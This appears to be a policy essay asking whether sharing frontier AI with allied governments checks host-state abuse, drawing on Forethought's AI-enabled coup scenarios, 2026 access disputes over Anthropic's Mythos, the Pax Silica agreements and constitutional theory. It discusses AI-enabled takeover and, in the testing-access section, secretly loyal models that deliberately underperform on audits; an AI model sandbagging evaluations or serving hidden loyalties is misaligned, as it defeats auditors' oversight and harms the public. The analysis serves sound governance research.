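# Sharing frontier AI within an alliance: a check on power or a larger monopoly?

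## What does sharing frontier AI with allies involve, and what is the objection to it?

Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems at a given time. The companies that build them are now mostly American, which makes the United States the host state, the country whose law and force govern the developers. This gives the US government control over who may use their models. CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026) reports, based on a Commerce Department letter that Reuters had seen, that on 26 June 2026 the government allowed Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, to release Claude Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners". Nine days later, Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* that Washington decides which NATO allies may use the most cyber-capable models.

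Some proposals to prevent abuse of frontier AI would have the host state share control of it with several allied governments, in the hope that no single government would then hold the most capable systems alone. The host state and the governments it treats as partners, democratic or not, form an allied bloc, and any country the bloc does not admit is an outsider. The objection is that allies think alike and profit together, so sharing only turns the monopoly into a club, a closed group whose members share something valuable and decide who else may have it.

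### The fear of exclusive access

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to take over a state, including an established democracy. Even dictators need people, and those people can resist. Soldiers can refuse to fire, civil servants can stall and workers can strike. If AI systems that obey one leader replace them, they can no longer resist by refusing to work. Builders could also make AI systems secretly loyal to themselves. The third risk, and the one that sharing mainly addresses, is that a few executives or officials could gain exclusive access to superhuman abilities in weapons design, strategic planning, persuasion and cyber offence.

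One of their scenarios shows what an ally would face. A head of state cites national security to put all frontier AI development under a new agency, and keeps personal access to a huge AI workforce, which helps his party win landslide elections. He monitors the population and prosecutes opponents selectively. He then launches a cyberattack on his own country's infrastructure and blames a foreign power, which gives him grounds for emergency powers. In the end he dissolves the legislature, and nobody can stop him.

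Other countries have a stake in this too. Forethought warns that the leaders of a successful coup in the leading AI country could go on to control the rest of the world. *AI-enabled coups*, a forum post summarising the work, goes further and says that a coup there might well be the best first step for someone who wanted world domination.

All of this assumes AI much more capable than anything that existed in April 2025. Two later essays argue that AI is now closer to that level. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups* takes Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model that finds and exploits software flaws on its own, as a sign that a smaller group could now cause well-timed political disruption. *The coup that arrived early* objects that the remedies proposed in 2025 depend on a period of preparation that may already be over. The essays make it plausible that decisions about who has access already matter, since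 companies and governments are making them now, but neither shows that anyone could carry out such a coup with current systems.

### Four things that "sharing" can mean

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Clare, Manning and Dennis) divides sharing into development resources (such as computing power), access to finished systems, and financial proceeds. That division makes sense for studying who gets richer, but if the worry is who could restrain the host state, it helps to ask instead what a recipient may learn, examine, run or decide.

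Information access means telling the recipient what a system can do and how its owners use it. Anthropic judged Mythos too dangerous for public release but described its abilities, so governments everywhere could read about a system they could not run. Suppose an ally of the rogue head of state received fuller reports, including records of how much computing power each user consumed. It might notice that one office was using most of the computing power. When the head of state blamed a foreign power for the cyberattack, it might also know that his own agency had a system able to carry one out. The ally could then warn others or publish what it knew. The weakness of information access is that the reports come from the people they might incriminate.

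Testing access lets a recipient measure a system's capabilities and safeguards for itself instead of relying on the developer's word. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups* recounts that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Mythos and found that it could execute multi-stage attacks. With deep enough access, a tester could also look for secret loyalties. Forethought would like auditors to see a model's internals, its training data and ideally the training code. But the developer chooses which version to hand over, and a leader could withhold a stronger one or instruct a secretly loyal model to do badly on the tests.

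With use access, a government runs the system for its own purposes. NATO's communications agency, for instance, uses OpenAI's cybersecurity models to protect allied networks, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*. In the coup scenario, use access would help an ally considerably. The ally could harden its own networks, investigate the staged attack and plan a response with advice closer in quality to the head of state's. But it would not see how he uses his copy. If the model runs on servers the host state controls, he can also cut the ally off when it needs the model most.

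Decision rights are a vote, a veto or physical control over what developers build and how governments use it. Forethought gives the example of the wartime Quebec Agreement, which set up a joint committee of American, British and Canadian members to manage the development of nuclear weapons. An ally with a veto could refuse consent to the new agency's next training run, and one that controls part of the supply chain for AI chips could stop shipping essential equipment. A veto restrains a leader only if he still honours agreements, whereas losing equipment would be a problem for him even if he doesn't, though perhaps only after months or years. Proposed voting rules vary a lot.

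### The case for sharing

Forethought argues that if everyone had the capabilities that help with seizing power, a small group would still struggle to take over a country, because others could use the same capabilities to resist. Publishing everything would therefore be the surest way to prevent exclusive access, but it would also give terrorists and hostile states capabilities that are dangerous in themselves, such as military research.

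A table in the report sets out this trade-off. It shows how two risks depend on who can use a dangerous capability: the risk of a coup, and the risk of proliferation to terrorists or foreign adversaries. Coup risk is very high with a single holder, and the three researchers strongly recommend against having one. Giving nobody access looks safest only if the guardrails hold, because an insider who can get round them becomes the single holder. The researchers therefore recommend sharing dangerous capabilities with several trusted parties and having several parties monitor their use. The table covers only dangerous capabilities, since the researchers think developers can release most capabilities to the public with negligible risk.

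They then vary the advice by type of capability:

- Military capabilities should not spread widely, though several government bodies should oversee them.
- Cyber capabilities should go first to the people who secure critical systems.
- Employees and auditors should have the capabilities for AI research and development, so that nobody can build in secret loyalties that others are unable to detect.
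- Strategic planning should usually be available to all. Where that is too risky, access should still extend to auditors, to all political parties and to foreign governments.

This breakdown names foreign governments only under strategy. It includes no promise to share cyber models with allies as such, though a cyber model is the system an ally would most want for its own defence.

Forethought's recommendations for allied countries are modest. It considers it essential to share information with employees of the AI project, executive officials, legislators from all major parties, and expert bodies such as AI safety institutes and independent auditors. It puts allied countries in a further group, with academics, civil society and journalists, whom developers should inform "where possible". If a government merges frontier development into one central project, Forethought says legislative committees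 and courts should oversee it, and "ideally" allied nations too. It adds in a note that such a project should ideally share its capabilities with foreign governments and safety institutes. Countries could also divide authority over decisions, either through a formal agreement like the Quebec one or in practice, by supporting AI development and the chip supply chain in several countries. Forethought considers contracts between AI companies and governments a more promising and tractable way to spread influence.

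This plan relies mainly on restraints inside the host state, with allies as a supplement. Even if the objection to allied sharing is right, it doesn't undermine the rest of the plan. The objection is more serious for anyone who treats the alliance as the main safeguard, for instance because the host state's own legislature and courts have already failed.

The researchers concede that a powerful leader could remove many of their safeguards on the way to seizing power, but they give two replies. First, other powerful actors would lose by the removal and could resist it. Second, many would-be usurpers are opportunists who act only when they have an easy chance, so even a removable safeguard deters some of them. Applied to allies, the first reply depends on their being able and willing to resist, and the objection is that they are not.

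### What counts as a check

Forethought recommends sharing with "multiple independent stakeholders". Their independence matters because the number of holders alone doesn't show how widely power is spread. Forethought's earlier paper *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) explains why in discussing whether Western countries should merge their efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AI that roughly matches people across most kinds of work). Competing companies have reasons to scrutinise each other's systems. If they merge, and the merged project grows close to the US government, the staff and computers remain but there are fewer separate centres of power. The losses include actors with "the technical expertise and incentives to expose malpractice".

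Expertise and incentive are two conditions for a check, and there must be a third, because exposing an abuse does not always end it. A check, then, is an actor that meets all three of these conditions:

1. Knowledge: it can learn of the abuse.
2. Motive: it has a reason to oppose the abuse.
3. Means: it can stop the abuse.

An ally has some means of stopping an abuse if it can pass evidence to a court or legislature in the host state that can still act. Against a leader who has already dissolved the legislature, the same evidence may achieve nothing. These means also may not last. The 2024 paper predicts that checks based on policy will be easier to reverse than checks that arise because rivals must compete to survive. Access that the host state grants as a favour is a check based on policy.

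### The objection, step by step

The objection runs as follows:

1. Allied governments have interests similar to the host state's.
2. They depend on the host state, for frontier AI and often for their defence.
3. They gain from keeping outsiders out.
4. Therefore sharing adds holders of power without adding checks.

According to premises 1 and 3, allies will not want to stop what the host state does. According to premise 2, they will have few means to do so, since a dependent government has little to threaten with. None of the premises is about what allies would know, so someone who makes this objection can grant that allies with testing access would learn a great deal and still insist that this knowledge would not restrain the host state.

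Premise 2 has the most support. Clare and colleagues note that some forms of sharing could make recipients dependent on frontier states, which could then use that dependence to influence them, and that a frontier state with geopolitical aims may see this as an advantage. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups* argues that a state is not fully sovereign if it needs privileged access to an American company's systems to defend its own networks. On this view, generous use access could leave an ally less able to object than before, because it would risk losing that access.

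*Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on benefit-sharing as a tool of American policy, proposes a bargain that illustrates premise 3. The United States would give allied states monitored access to private frontier models, and in exchange those states would act at home to prevent the spread of weaponised AI. Many outsiders would also like there to be fewer AI weapons, so the aim need not be selfish. Still, members would receive something scarce in return for helping to control its spread, and they would give up part of that advantage if they let everyone in. Because this is only a proposal, it does not show what allies would actually do.

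Premise 1 is the weakest. A reader's comment under *AI-enabled coups* argues that if one government controls an AI system capable of taking over the world, nobody represents the people outside that country, even without a coup. With "bloc" in place of "country", this is the outsiders' complaint about a club of allies, and it is close to the whole objection. But the original comment also counts against premise 1, because the allies are themselves outside the host country. A faction that seized power in Washington could turn on London or Tokyo as easily as on anyone else. Allied interests resemble the host state's on some matters and clash with them on others, and the premise requires them to be alike when someone is abusing power.

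The objection therefore has a strong and a weak version. The strong version is that sharing adds no check on any abuse. One realistic case in which an ally would learn of an abuse, oppose it and be able to stop it would refute this. The weak version is that sharing checks some abuses but leaves others unchanged or makes them worse. On this view, allies might resist host-state misuse, in which the host government or a faction in it uses frontier AI to entrench itself or harm others, at least when the allies would be among the victims. They would not resist joint misuse, which is abuse that several members carry out, assist or knowingly tolerate. Sharing might make joint misuse worse, because more governments would have the systems to take part in it.

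*AI-enabled coups will happen first in developing countries* gives some support to the weak claim. The essay predicts that small groups will first use frontier AI to seize lasting power in countries that consume it without producing it, where the guardrails that protect people in the producing countries do not reach. If that prediction is right, the first victims would mostly be outside the bloc, and harm to outsiders gives its members the least reason to confront the host state. This is only a prediction, but it means that one counterexample, however convincing, is not enough to refute the weak claim. A defender of allied sharing would have to show that the abuses it prevents are worse, or more likely, than the ones it leaves unchecked or encourages.

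## What have allied governments been given so far?

Events in 2026 provided a rough test of the objection's second premise, that allies depend on the host state. Within a few weeks, organisations in allied countries gained access to one of Anthropic's most advanced models, an American order led Anthropic to switch off its top models, and access returned on terms set by Washington. Many of these countries belonged, or were about to belong, to Pax Silica, an American partnership on AI supply chains, but this did not prevent them from losing access.

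### The Mythos rounds and the June order

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, the first version of the model, to the American and British governments and to about 50 organisations. In June it extended access to organisations in more countries. By mid-June, select organisations in "more than 15 countries" had received Mythos, according to a company statement in Republic World's *G7 Leaders Discuss ‘Trusted Partners’ Access to Cutting-Edge US AI Models*. These organisations, which included power, water, healthcare and communications providers, were given the model to scan their own computer systems for weaknesses.

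This access let recipients use Mythos for a narrow purpose, but it did not show a water company how American agencies used the model. Britain had more access because its AI Security Institute could test the model. The European Union had less, and in mid-June it was still asking for Mythos so that it could study the implications. Anthropic chose who got access, and even an ally as large as the EU had no evident way to make it choose differently.

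On Friday 12 June the US government took over that choice when President Trump, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its most advanced models. The order was an export control, a legal restriction on passing goods or technology to foreigners. Anthropic responded by disabling its two most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, for all users, including Americans. Republic World gives no reason for disabling them for everyone, but one likely reason is that a company serving customers over the internet cannot easily tell which of them, or which of their employees, are foreign nationals.

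The order based access to Mythos 5 on nationality, and the reports mention no exception for allies, so a Japanese power company had no more right to use the model than a Chinese one.

So an ally can lose use access overnight. Nothing suggests that Washington aimed the June order at allies or issued it in response to anything they had done, so the order is not direct evidence of whether an American government would cut off one ally to silence a complaint. But an ally considering a complaint would surely remember the order.

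### "Trusted partners" at Evian

Three days later the leaders of the G7, seven wealthy democracies, met at Evian in France. Republic World, citing three diplomatic sources, reports that representatives of several countries discussed wider access with the Americans, mainly Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, at the opening dinner. They discussed letting selected "trusted partners" use the advanced models despite the restrictions. One source said the partners could be countries or companies. The White House said only that it was keeping communication open with its allies and still working on its security concerns about Anthropic's model.

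The allies came to Evian as petitioners. None of the sources mentions a threat, or anything the allies offered or withheld in return, although diplomats who talk to reporters during a negotiation may well leave such things out. An agreement would have let G7 countries build stronger cyber defences against rivals such as China. That is a sensible goal, but it again involves only use access. Reportedly, nobody at Evian asked how the American government was using Mythos itself, or sought a say in it. Even if the allies had got everything they are known to have discussed, they would have been no better able to restrain Washington.

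The US government's letter of 26 June let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to "trusted partners". Albergotti and Smith (2026) reported in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* that these were more than 100 American institutions, including major companies and government agencies. At Evian ten days earlier, the phrase could have meant allies such as Germany or Japan. Allied governments with their own networks to defend now had to wait behind American firms.

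The government lifted the controls at the end of the month, within about two weeks of the allies' requests for wider access. Those requests may have helped, but there was also plenty of pressure at home, because American customers had lost the models too and Anthropic had lost the use of its best products. Americans got Mythos 5 back first, which suggests that the domestic pressure mattered more. The Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access, so the allies regained the model with no assurance that they would keep it.

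### What Europe could use, and what has changed since

From 12 June until the end of the month, nobody in the EU could run Mythos 5 or Fable 5. The shutdown covered only those two models, so Europeans presumably kept access to Anthropic's older ones. The order made little immediate difference to the EU institutions that wanted to study Mythos, because they were already waiting for access. Anthropic could serve European customers again after the controls ended, but it is unclear whether the EU has since received Mythos for its own study.

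The American government now has a "trusted partner" programme. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes it as a way for companies to get the most advanced models before the public does. Early access could matter a lot for defence, because whoever has a strong cyber model first can repair their software before attackers have the same tool. The description refers to companies, so it is unclear whether or how an allied government could join.

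European leaders have started to talk as if they might lose access to American technology. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, told a technology summit at the Élysée Palace in Paris that the United States and China had both restricted access to leading technologies over the past year, according to CursDeGuvernare's *8 companii europene din Franța, Germania și Țările de Jos*. Her pairing of the two countries is notable coming from an ally, although the quoted remark does not mention Mythos. She wanted investment to go where the risks of dependence are greatest. At the same event, Mistral, a French AI company, and ASML, a Dutch maker of chip-production equipment, announced that they would build computing infrastructure in Europe for training and running advanced models. The Commission is also preparing a fund that could invest in AI, chips and satellite communications.

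If such plans work, each American cut-off will make the next one less effective, because allies will have alternatives. That gives Washington a reason to use its power sparingly, though a weak one for now. Having a data centre is still far from having a model that can do what Mythos does, and the most impressive figure from the summit, up to €150 billion a year for the European economy by 2030–2035, comes from a joint declaration by the companies and governments promoting the projects.

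### Pax Silica

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to coordinate the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips. VOA (2026) lists Japan, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Israel as signatories of the founding declaration alongside the US. Компьютерное Обозрение's *США створюють коаліцію Pax Silica для ізоляції Китаю щодо АІ-технологій* counts seven signatories, including the United Kingdom, and adds that the United Arab Emirates and the Netherlands attended the first summit without signing.

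The founding declaration mentions frontier models. Its signatories encourage one another to form partnerships in strategic parts of the technology supply chain, including software, advanced foundation models (large general-purpose models such as Claude), semiconductors, transport and energy. An ally could cite this when asking for access, but a government that "encourages efforts" has not committed to supplying anything. The European Commission has also confirmed that the declaration is a political statement with no legal force, according to *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

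Pax Silica membership did not secure allies' access to American models in the summer of 2026. Japan, South Korea, Australia and Israel had been members for half a year when the June order shut out foreign nationals. The Dutch trade minister signed the Pax Silica declaration in Washington on 23 June, while Mythos 5 and Fable 5 were still unavailable. *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (IANS, 2026) reports that American officials launched new initiatives at the Pax Silica summit on 25 June, including a Declaration on AI Opportunity that favours growth over restrictions and a platform called Pax Pass to ease the movement of valuable AI supply-chain products between members. The next day, the US government let Anthropic restore American institutions' access to Mythos 5.

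None of this broke a promise, because Pax Silica had never guaranteed anyone access to a model. The State Department runs the partnership, the letter of 26 June came from the Commerce Department, and the two may not have coordinated. This was about as good a time as any for a member to claim special treatment, but there is no sign that any member got it.

Ten more members still joined at the 2026 summit, according to Outlook India's *India Joins US-Led San Francisco Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains*: the EU, three of its member states (Germany, Greece and the Netherlands), five Latin American countries including El Salvador, and Kazakhstan. Italy joined on 31 July. France has been much less enthusiastic. Tao, relaying a Euronews report, cites French criticism of the initiative as an attempt to "colonize Europe".

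### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026 ten members signed a further text, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. They were Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces the State Department's release, which includes the declaration's full text. The declaration uses "super intelligence" where most people would say "AI". According to a footnote, the two terms mean the same thing to some participants.

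In the declaration the ten governments affirm that economic security is fundamental to national security, and they agree on two categories of things to protect:

- Sensitive technologies are the goods, software, materials and knowledge that AI supply chains need, where theft or hostile acquisition would give someone a military or intelligence advantage, or economic leverage over the participants. The category also takes in technologies whose misuse could seriously threaten the participants' security.
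- Critical infrastructure covers the ports, transport, communications, energy systems and digital platforms that those supply chains run on.

They call the protection of both a "shared endeavor" and resolve to set up working groups. The five proposed so far would cover pro-innovation policy, the use of AI in key sectors, supply chains, security hubs for those supply chains, and the security and resilience of AI.

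The declaration never mentions AI models and grants no access to them. Its preamble recognises the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies", without requiring anyone to provide it. The only other mention of "access" is in a passage on protecting sensitive technologies from "undue access, influence, or control". The definition of sensitive technologies plausibly covers frontier models, since they are software and a hostile government that stole one would gain an obvious military advantage. On that reading, the members have agreed to help guard American models without agreeing on which members may use them.

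An ally could try to use the declaration to its own advantage. The signatories want to reduce excessive dependencies, partly by building up "trusted capabilities across the participants", and to coordinate against economic coercion. When the State Department launched Pax Silica, it referred to "coercive dependencies", which VOA explains as reliance on suppliers who could use that position to apply pressure. A European hospital network that needs Mythos to find its own security flaws fits this description fairly well. However, the declaration has no procedure for coercion by a member, and the signatories' repeated use of "trusted" suggests that they were thinking of suppliers outside the group.

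The working groups could eventually give allied governments access to information, for instance if members of the security group told one another what new models can do, but so far the groups are mostly plans. *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026), from the Emirati state news agency WAM, reports that participants discussed what the proposed groups could deliver over the next six months. Funding is also uncertain. *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) notes that the State Department announced in March that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but its publisher, Bureaucracy Times, could not establish how much, if any, the government had spent. Outlook India, relaying the Financial Times, adds that the signatories agreed to draw up a joint list of critical technologies to protect against Chinese influence. The declaration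 contains no such list, so the agreement, if it exists, is not part of that text.

### The Europeans hesitate

The Commission, Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands did not sign in San Francisco. A News, citing the Financial Times, reported that Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, expected all four to sign the following week. It is unclear whether they have. A Bureaucracy Times article published on 3 December counted only ten signatories, but it is datelined 17 November, so it is poor evidence about later signings.

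The delay came from opposition to the American draft, which Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) had reported three days before the ceremony. According to Key4biz's *Pax Silica, l’UE frena l'ampliamento del patto voluto dagli USA*, some governments thought "sensitive technologies" and "critical infrastructure" were so vague that Washington could introduce almost any restriction and ask its allies to follow. In 2025 the Biden administration had drawn up rules that would have limited access to the most advanced AI chips in several countries, including some EU members. The Trump administration withdrew the plan, but these governments had it in mind as a precedent. They also suspected that the working group on pro-innovation policy might be used to press the EU to change its AI law. The Commission wanted a note clarifying that "super intelligence"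 means artificial intelligence in the EU context. On 11 November the member states authorised the Commission to negotiate, but they had not yet settled whether it could sign.

The signed text contains a footnote on this point. If European objections led to it, an ally changed an American document, though only slightly.

This episode is evidence against the objection's first premise, that allies have interests similar to the host state's. European governments saw a conflict and were slow to sign. But they were defending their own freedom to make laws and trade, which is much easier to fight for than the rights of outsiders, or of Americans living under a misbehaving government. The worry about the policy group also shows that the host state could use a shared institution to restrain its allies, the opposite of what people hoping for a check on Washington want.

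### Who counts as a partner

The signatories call themselves "aligned partners", which seems to mean that they have a useful place in the supply chain and are willing to follow the American approach to securing it. They are not united by democracy or a defence treaty. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which both signed in San Francisco, are hereditary monarchies, while Canada, a democracy and a member of NATO and the G7, is not among the ten. Kazakhstan and El Salvador belong to the wider Pax Silica group. China's foreign ministry responded by complaining about closed and exclusive groupings.

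The existing partnership includes a Gulf monarchy, so it doesn't support the argument that sharing is safe because free countries would share only with each other. Like any state, the monarchy might oppose an American abuse that threatened its own interests, but it would have little reason to object on behalf of American democracy.

### Use access, and who can end it

The table sorts the arrangements by kind of access. It includes the NATO communications agency's use of OpenAI's cybersecurity models.

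| Arrangement | What allies received | Kind of access | Who can revoke it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview for the British government | A model to examine | Testing | Anthropic, or the US government through export controls |
| Mythos for organisations in more than 15 countries | A tool to scan their own systems | Use | Anthropic, or the US government through export controls |
| OpenAI's models at NATO's communications agency | Tools to defend allied networks | Use | OpenAI, or the US government through export controls |
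| G7 "trusted partners" talks, June 2026 | A proposal under discussion | None yet; use was the aim | Nothing to revoke |
| Anthropic's top models since the end of June | Renewed availability | Use | Anthropic or the US Commerce Department |
| White House "trusted partner" programme | Early models for companies; the place of allied governments is unclear | Use | The White House |
| Pax Silica declaration | Non-binding cooperation on supply chains | None | Any member can disregard it |
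| San Francisco Declaration | Shared definitions and proposed working groups | None yet; perhaps information later | Any member can disregard it |

For every arrangement in the table that lets an ally run or examine a model, an American company or the American government can withdraw that access. None of the arrangements gives allies decision rights. Some give allies formal standing as signatories and others give them access to models, but none gives them both.

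In 2026, allies have mainly been given permission to use frontier models, which the host state can withdraw at will. To act as a check on the host state, an ally needs knowledge, motive and means. British testers have some knowledge of what Mythos can do, but not of how American agencies use it. There is no evidence from 2026 about motive, because no ally had to decide whether to oppose a known abuse. None of the arrangements gives allies any means of opposing one. The public record may be incomplete, since the Five Eyes (the intelligence partnership of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) could be sharing much more in secret.

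These arrangements do not restrain a president, but a defender of allied sharing can fairly reply that companies and governments set them up to repair software and secure supply chains. A scheme designed as a check might do better. It would require Washington to give up the power to cut its allies off, though, and Washington deliberately kept that power when it lifted the controls in June.

The allies have one possible hold over the host state, though none of these arrangements created it. The Dutch company ASML makes chipmaking machines that the United States needs. *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that in the week the Netherlands joined Pax Silica, it was lobbying Washington against a bill that would let the United States block some of ASML's sales to China. Even with this possible hold, the Dutch were trying to stop Washington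 from taking control of those sales.

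## When does another government in the circle add a check?

Even if a better scheme gave allied governments the means to restrain Washington, they would still have to want to use them. Writers on constitutions have argued for more than two centuries about when one holder of power will restrain another. Most were writing about the branches of a single government, but much of what they wrote applies to allies too.

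### Madison on shared motives

The classic argument for adding members comes from James Madison, a framer of the US Constitution. In *The Federalist 10*, a newspaper essay of November 1787, he asked how a republic could keep factions from oppressing people. He defined a faction as a group of citizens whose common passion or interest runs against the rights of others or the good of the whole community. He thought a minority faction was the easier problem, because the majority can vote it down. A majority faction can use the vote to oppress, and Madison did not trust morality or religion to stop it. The only remedies he saw were to keep a majority from having the same motive at the same time, or to keep its members from acting on that motive together.

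He argued that a larger republic helps with both. It includes more parties and interests, so a majority is less likely to share a motive for oppressing anyone. If it does share one, its members have more trouble discovering how strong they are and acting together. People who know their purposes are unjust also distrust one another, and this distrust grows with the number who have to agree.

Much of this supports the case for allied sharing. Suppose the host state wanted partners for a plan to use frontier AI to rig elections in a third country. Ten governments would be harder to recruit than two, and any one of them could leak the plan.

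But in Madison's argument, the variety of interests protects people, and a new member does not always bring a new interest. Five governments that fear the same rival share the same interest on that subject. Size also does less to prevent coordination in an alliance than in a large republic. Madison thought that a very small democracy, whose citizens assemble in person, had no cure for faction because the assembly lets the majority communicate and plan. Allied governments can also communicate and plan easily, since their leaders meet at summits and their officials talk all year.

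The difficulty is greater for outsiders. Madison's remedy of enlarging the republic protects people who live inside it, where they can vote and join the next majority. Enlarging an alliance from four members to eight gives no such protection to a country still outside it. To that country, the bloc looks more like an unelected ruler. In *The Federalist 51* (February 1788), Madison considered whether an authority independent of society, such as a hereditary one, could protect a minority. He called it a precarious security because such an authority might side with the majority or turn against everyone.

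### Madison on rival ambitions

In host-state misuse, the danger comes from one powerful member rather than a majority, and *The Federalist 51* deals with this more directly. Madison wanted each department of government to have a will of its own, so the others should have as little say as possible in choosing its members and should not control their pay. Each department also needed "constitutional means, and personal motives" to resist the others. Means and motives are two of the three conditions for a check. Madison says little about the third, knowledge, perhaps because departments of the same government can usually see one another at work, which allied governments often can't do.

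Allied leaders do not owe their jobs to the American president. He chooses most of the senior officials around him, but not the British prime minister, who answers to British voters. Allies can still depend on the United States for AI models, however, and this dependence is the objection's second premise. Madison wrote that if judges depended on the legislature for their salaries, their independence in everything else would be "merely nominal". An ally that defends its hospitals and power stations with models that the Commerce Department can withdraw is in much the same position.

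Madison considered giving the executive an absolute veto over the legislature, but worried that the executive would be too timid to use it on ordinary occasions and might abuse it on extraordinary ones. An ally with a veto might likewise let many doubtful uses of AI pass because none was worth a quarrel, then block an urgent defensive measure to win a trade concession. Madison suggested linking the executive, the weaker department, with the weaker branch of the legislature, so that this branch would help defend the executive's rights. In an alliance, foreign testers might report to Congress as well as to their own governments, which would give them a partner with legal powers inside the host state.

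Some political scientists think international bodies already do something similar. Keohane, Macedo and Moravcsik, in *Democracy-Enhancing Multilateralism*, argue that multilateral institutions can improve democracy at home by limiting the power of special interests, protecting individual rights and raising the quality of debate. In an earlier draft, Keohane and colleagues conceded that many actual institutions do not have this effect. Gartzke and Naoi (2011), in *Multilateralism and Democracy*, object that international organisations can harm democracies because they are highly political. Keohane and colleagues replied in *Constitutional Democracy and World Politics* that the effect depends on how a particular organisation interacts with a country's own institutions on a given issue. That seems right, so we cannot infer much about an AI club from the fact that it is multilateral. A faction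 in Washington might find the club an obstacle, or might use it to get approval that Congress would refuse.

### When one party runs every branch

Law professors Levinson and Pildes think Madison's system often fails even inside the United States. According to NYU Law's *Legal Paper Makes Waves*, their article "Separation of Parties, Not Powers" (2006) argues that the framers did not foresee how party politics could override the constitutional structure. When one party controls both Congress and the presidency, members' wish to defend Congress as an institution is too weak to make them check the president. One party has controlled both more often than not since 1832.

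The two professors do not expect the courts to make up for this. Judges generally uphold what a president does if Congress authorised it or at least stayed silent. In 2004, the Supreme Court held that Congress's September 2001 authorisation of military force was enough to justify military detentions. The administration then relied on the same authorisation for its surveillance programme.

Allies' silence could have a similar effect. A president who had consulted four friendly governments before an operation could present it as a joint decision, and American judges and voters might then look at it less critically. In that case, sharing would weaken an existing check.

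Scholars disagree about how far party control explains the behaviour of Congress. New America's *There is no separation of powers without divided government* notes that Watergate, the Church Committee's inquiry into domestic spying and the Iran-Contra hearings all took place when Democrats controlled Congress and a Republican was president. These cases suggest that an opposing party helps, but they don't show that it is enough. Elinson, in *The Merits of Faction*, observes that divided government has become more common while Congress has struggled to keep up with a growing presidency, and concludes that much of the conventional thinking is wrong. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein praised Levinson and Pildes's paper but thought it might overstate its thesis in places, citing Arlen Specter, a Republican senator who tried to protect the powers of Congress under a Republican president. Specter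 had no notable success, however, so the example also supports their thesis.

The closest thing allies have to a shared party is a group of leaders who share an ideology or an enemy. One political camp will rarely run every allied government for long, because the allies hold elections at different times and with different voters. This gives an alliance an advantage over the branches of the American government, though the advantage is smaller if a leader can seize power during the few years when his friends are in office elsewhere.

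Levinson and Pildes would give the minority party oversight tools during one-party rule. Allies could copy this by letting opposition leaders in their own parliaments see what the government learns about frontier AI. A prime minister who wanted to ignore an American abuse would then face rivals who knew about it and could gain from exposing him.

### The absorption rule

*Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000) gives a more exact way to tell whether a new member matters. A veto player is a person or body whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. Each player has an ideal policy and, of any two policies, prefers the one closer to it. Only policies that every veto player prefers to the status quo can replace it, so whether a new member matters depends on this set of policies.

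Suppose a line measures how intensively the bloc uses frontier AI to spy on foreign populations, with the status quo at 0. The bloc has two members, with ideal points at 60 and 80, and each has a veto. The member at 60 prefers anything between 0 and 120 to the status quo, because all those points are less than 60 from its ideal. The member at 80 prefers anything between 0 and 160, so the two can agree on anything between 0 and 120.

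Now a third government joins, also with a veto. If its ideal point is 70, it prefers anything between 0 and 140 to the current level, and the range on which all three agree is still 0 to 120. In Tsebelis's terms, the existing members have absorbed the newcomer. If its ideal point is 30, it accepts only policies between 0 and 60, and the range shrinks by half. A newcomer at −20, which wants less spying than there is now, would block every increase.

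The two members would absorb any number of newcomers between 60 and 80, wherever the status quo was. A government prefers a new policy to the status quo if its ideal point is on the new policy's side of the midpoint between them. If 60 and 80 are both on that side, so is every point between them, so the newcomers would accept any change that both members accept. A newcomer at 90 also changes nothing when the status quo is 0. But if the status quo were 100, the original pair could agree on anything from 60 to 100, and the newcomer would narrow that range to between 80 and 100.

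The policy the members choose within the range depends on who makes proposals and who reacts to them, as the textbook chapter *Veto Players* points out. Suppose the host state is the member at 80 and makes the proposals. If only the member at 60 has to agree, the host state can get exactly what it wants, because 80 is much closer to 60 than 0 is. Once a member at 30 joins, the host state can get no more than about 60, because 60 and 0 are equally far from the newcomer's ideal. Foreign populations are then better off by 20 points, although the newcomer is barely better off than it would be at 0.

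Policy stability helps prevent new abuses, but Tsebelis stresses that it is only as desirable as the status quo. If a head of state already has a personal AI workforce as part of the status quo, an ally's veto cannot remove that workforce, because the members would have to agree on the change and he would refuse.

Another weakness is that a government may be able to bypass a veto, as a French case shows. A right-wing majority in parliament tried to pass government ordinances under President Mitterrand, a Socialist, who refused to sign them. He was a real veto player because he came from the opposing camp. The majority then introduced the same measures as ordinary laws, which did not need his signature. A host state that runs the models on its own servers could bypass an ally even more easily.

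### An illustrative model

A simple formula can combine the number of allies with their interests and their power. It is purely illustrative, since nobody has measured the quantities in it. If someone in the host state attempts an abuse, the chance that no ally stops it is

c + (1 − c)(1 − pq)^n

where:

- c is the share of abuses that benefit every member, so that no ally objects to them;
- p is the chance that an ally objects to one of the other abuses;
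- q is the chance that its objection succeeds;
- n is the number of allies.

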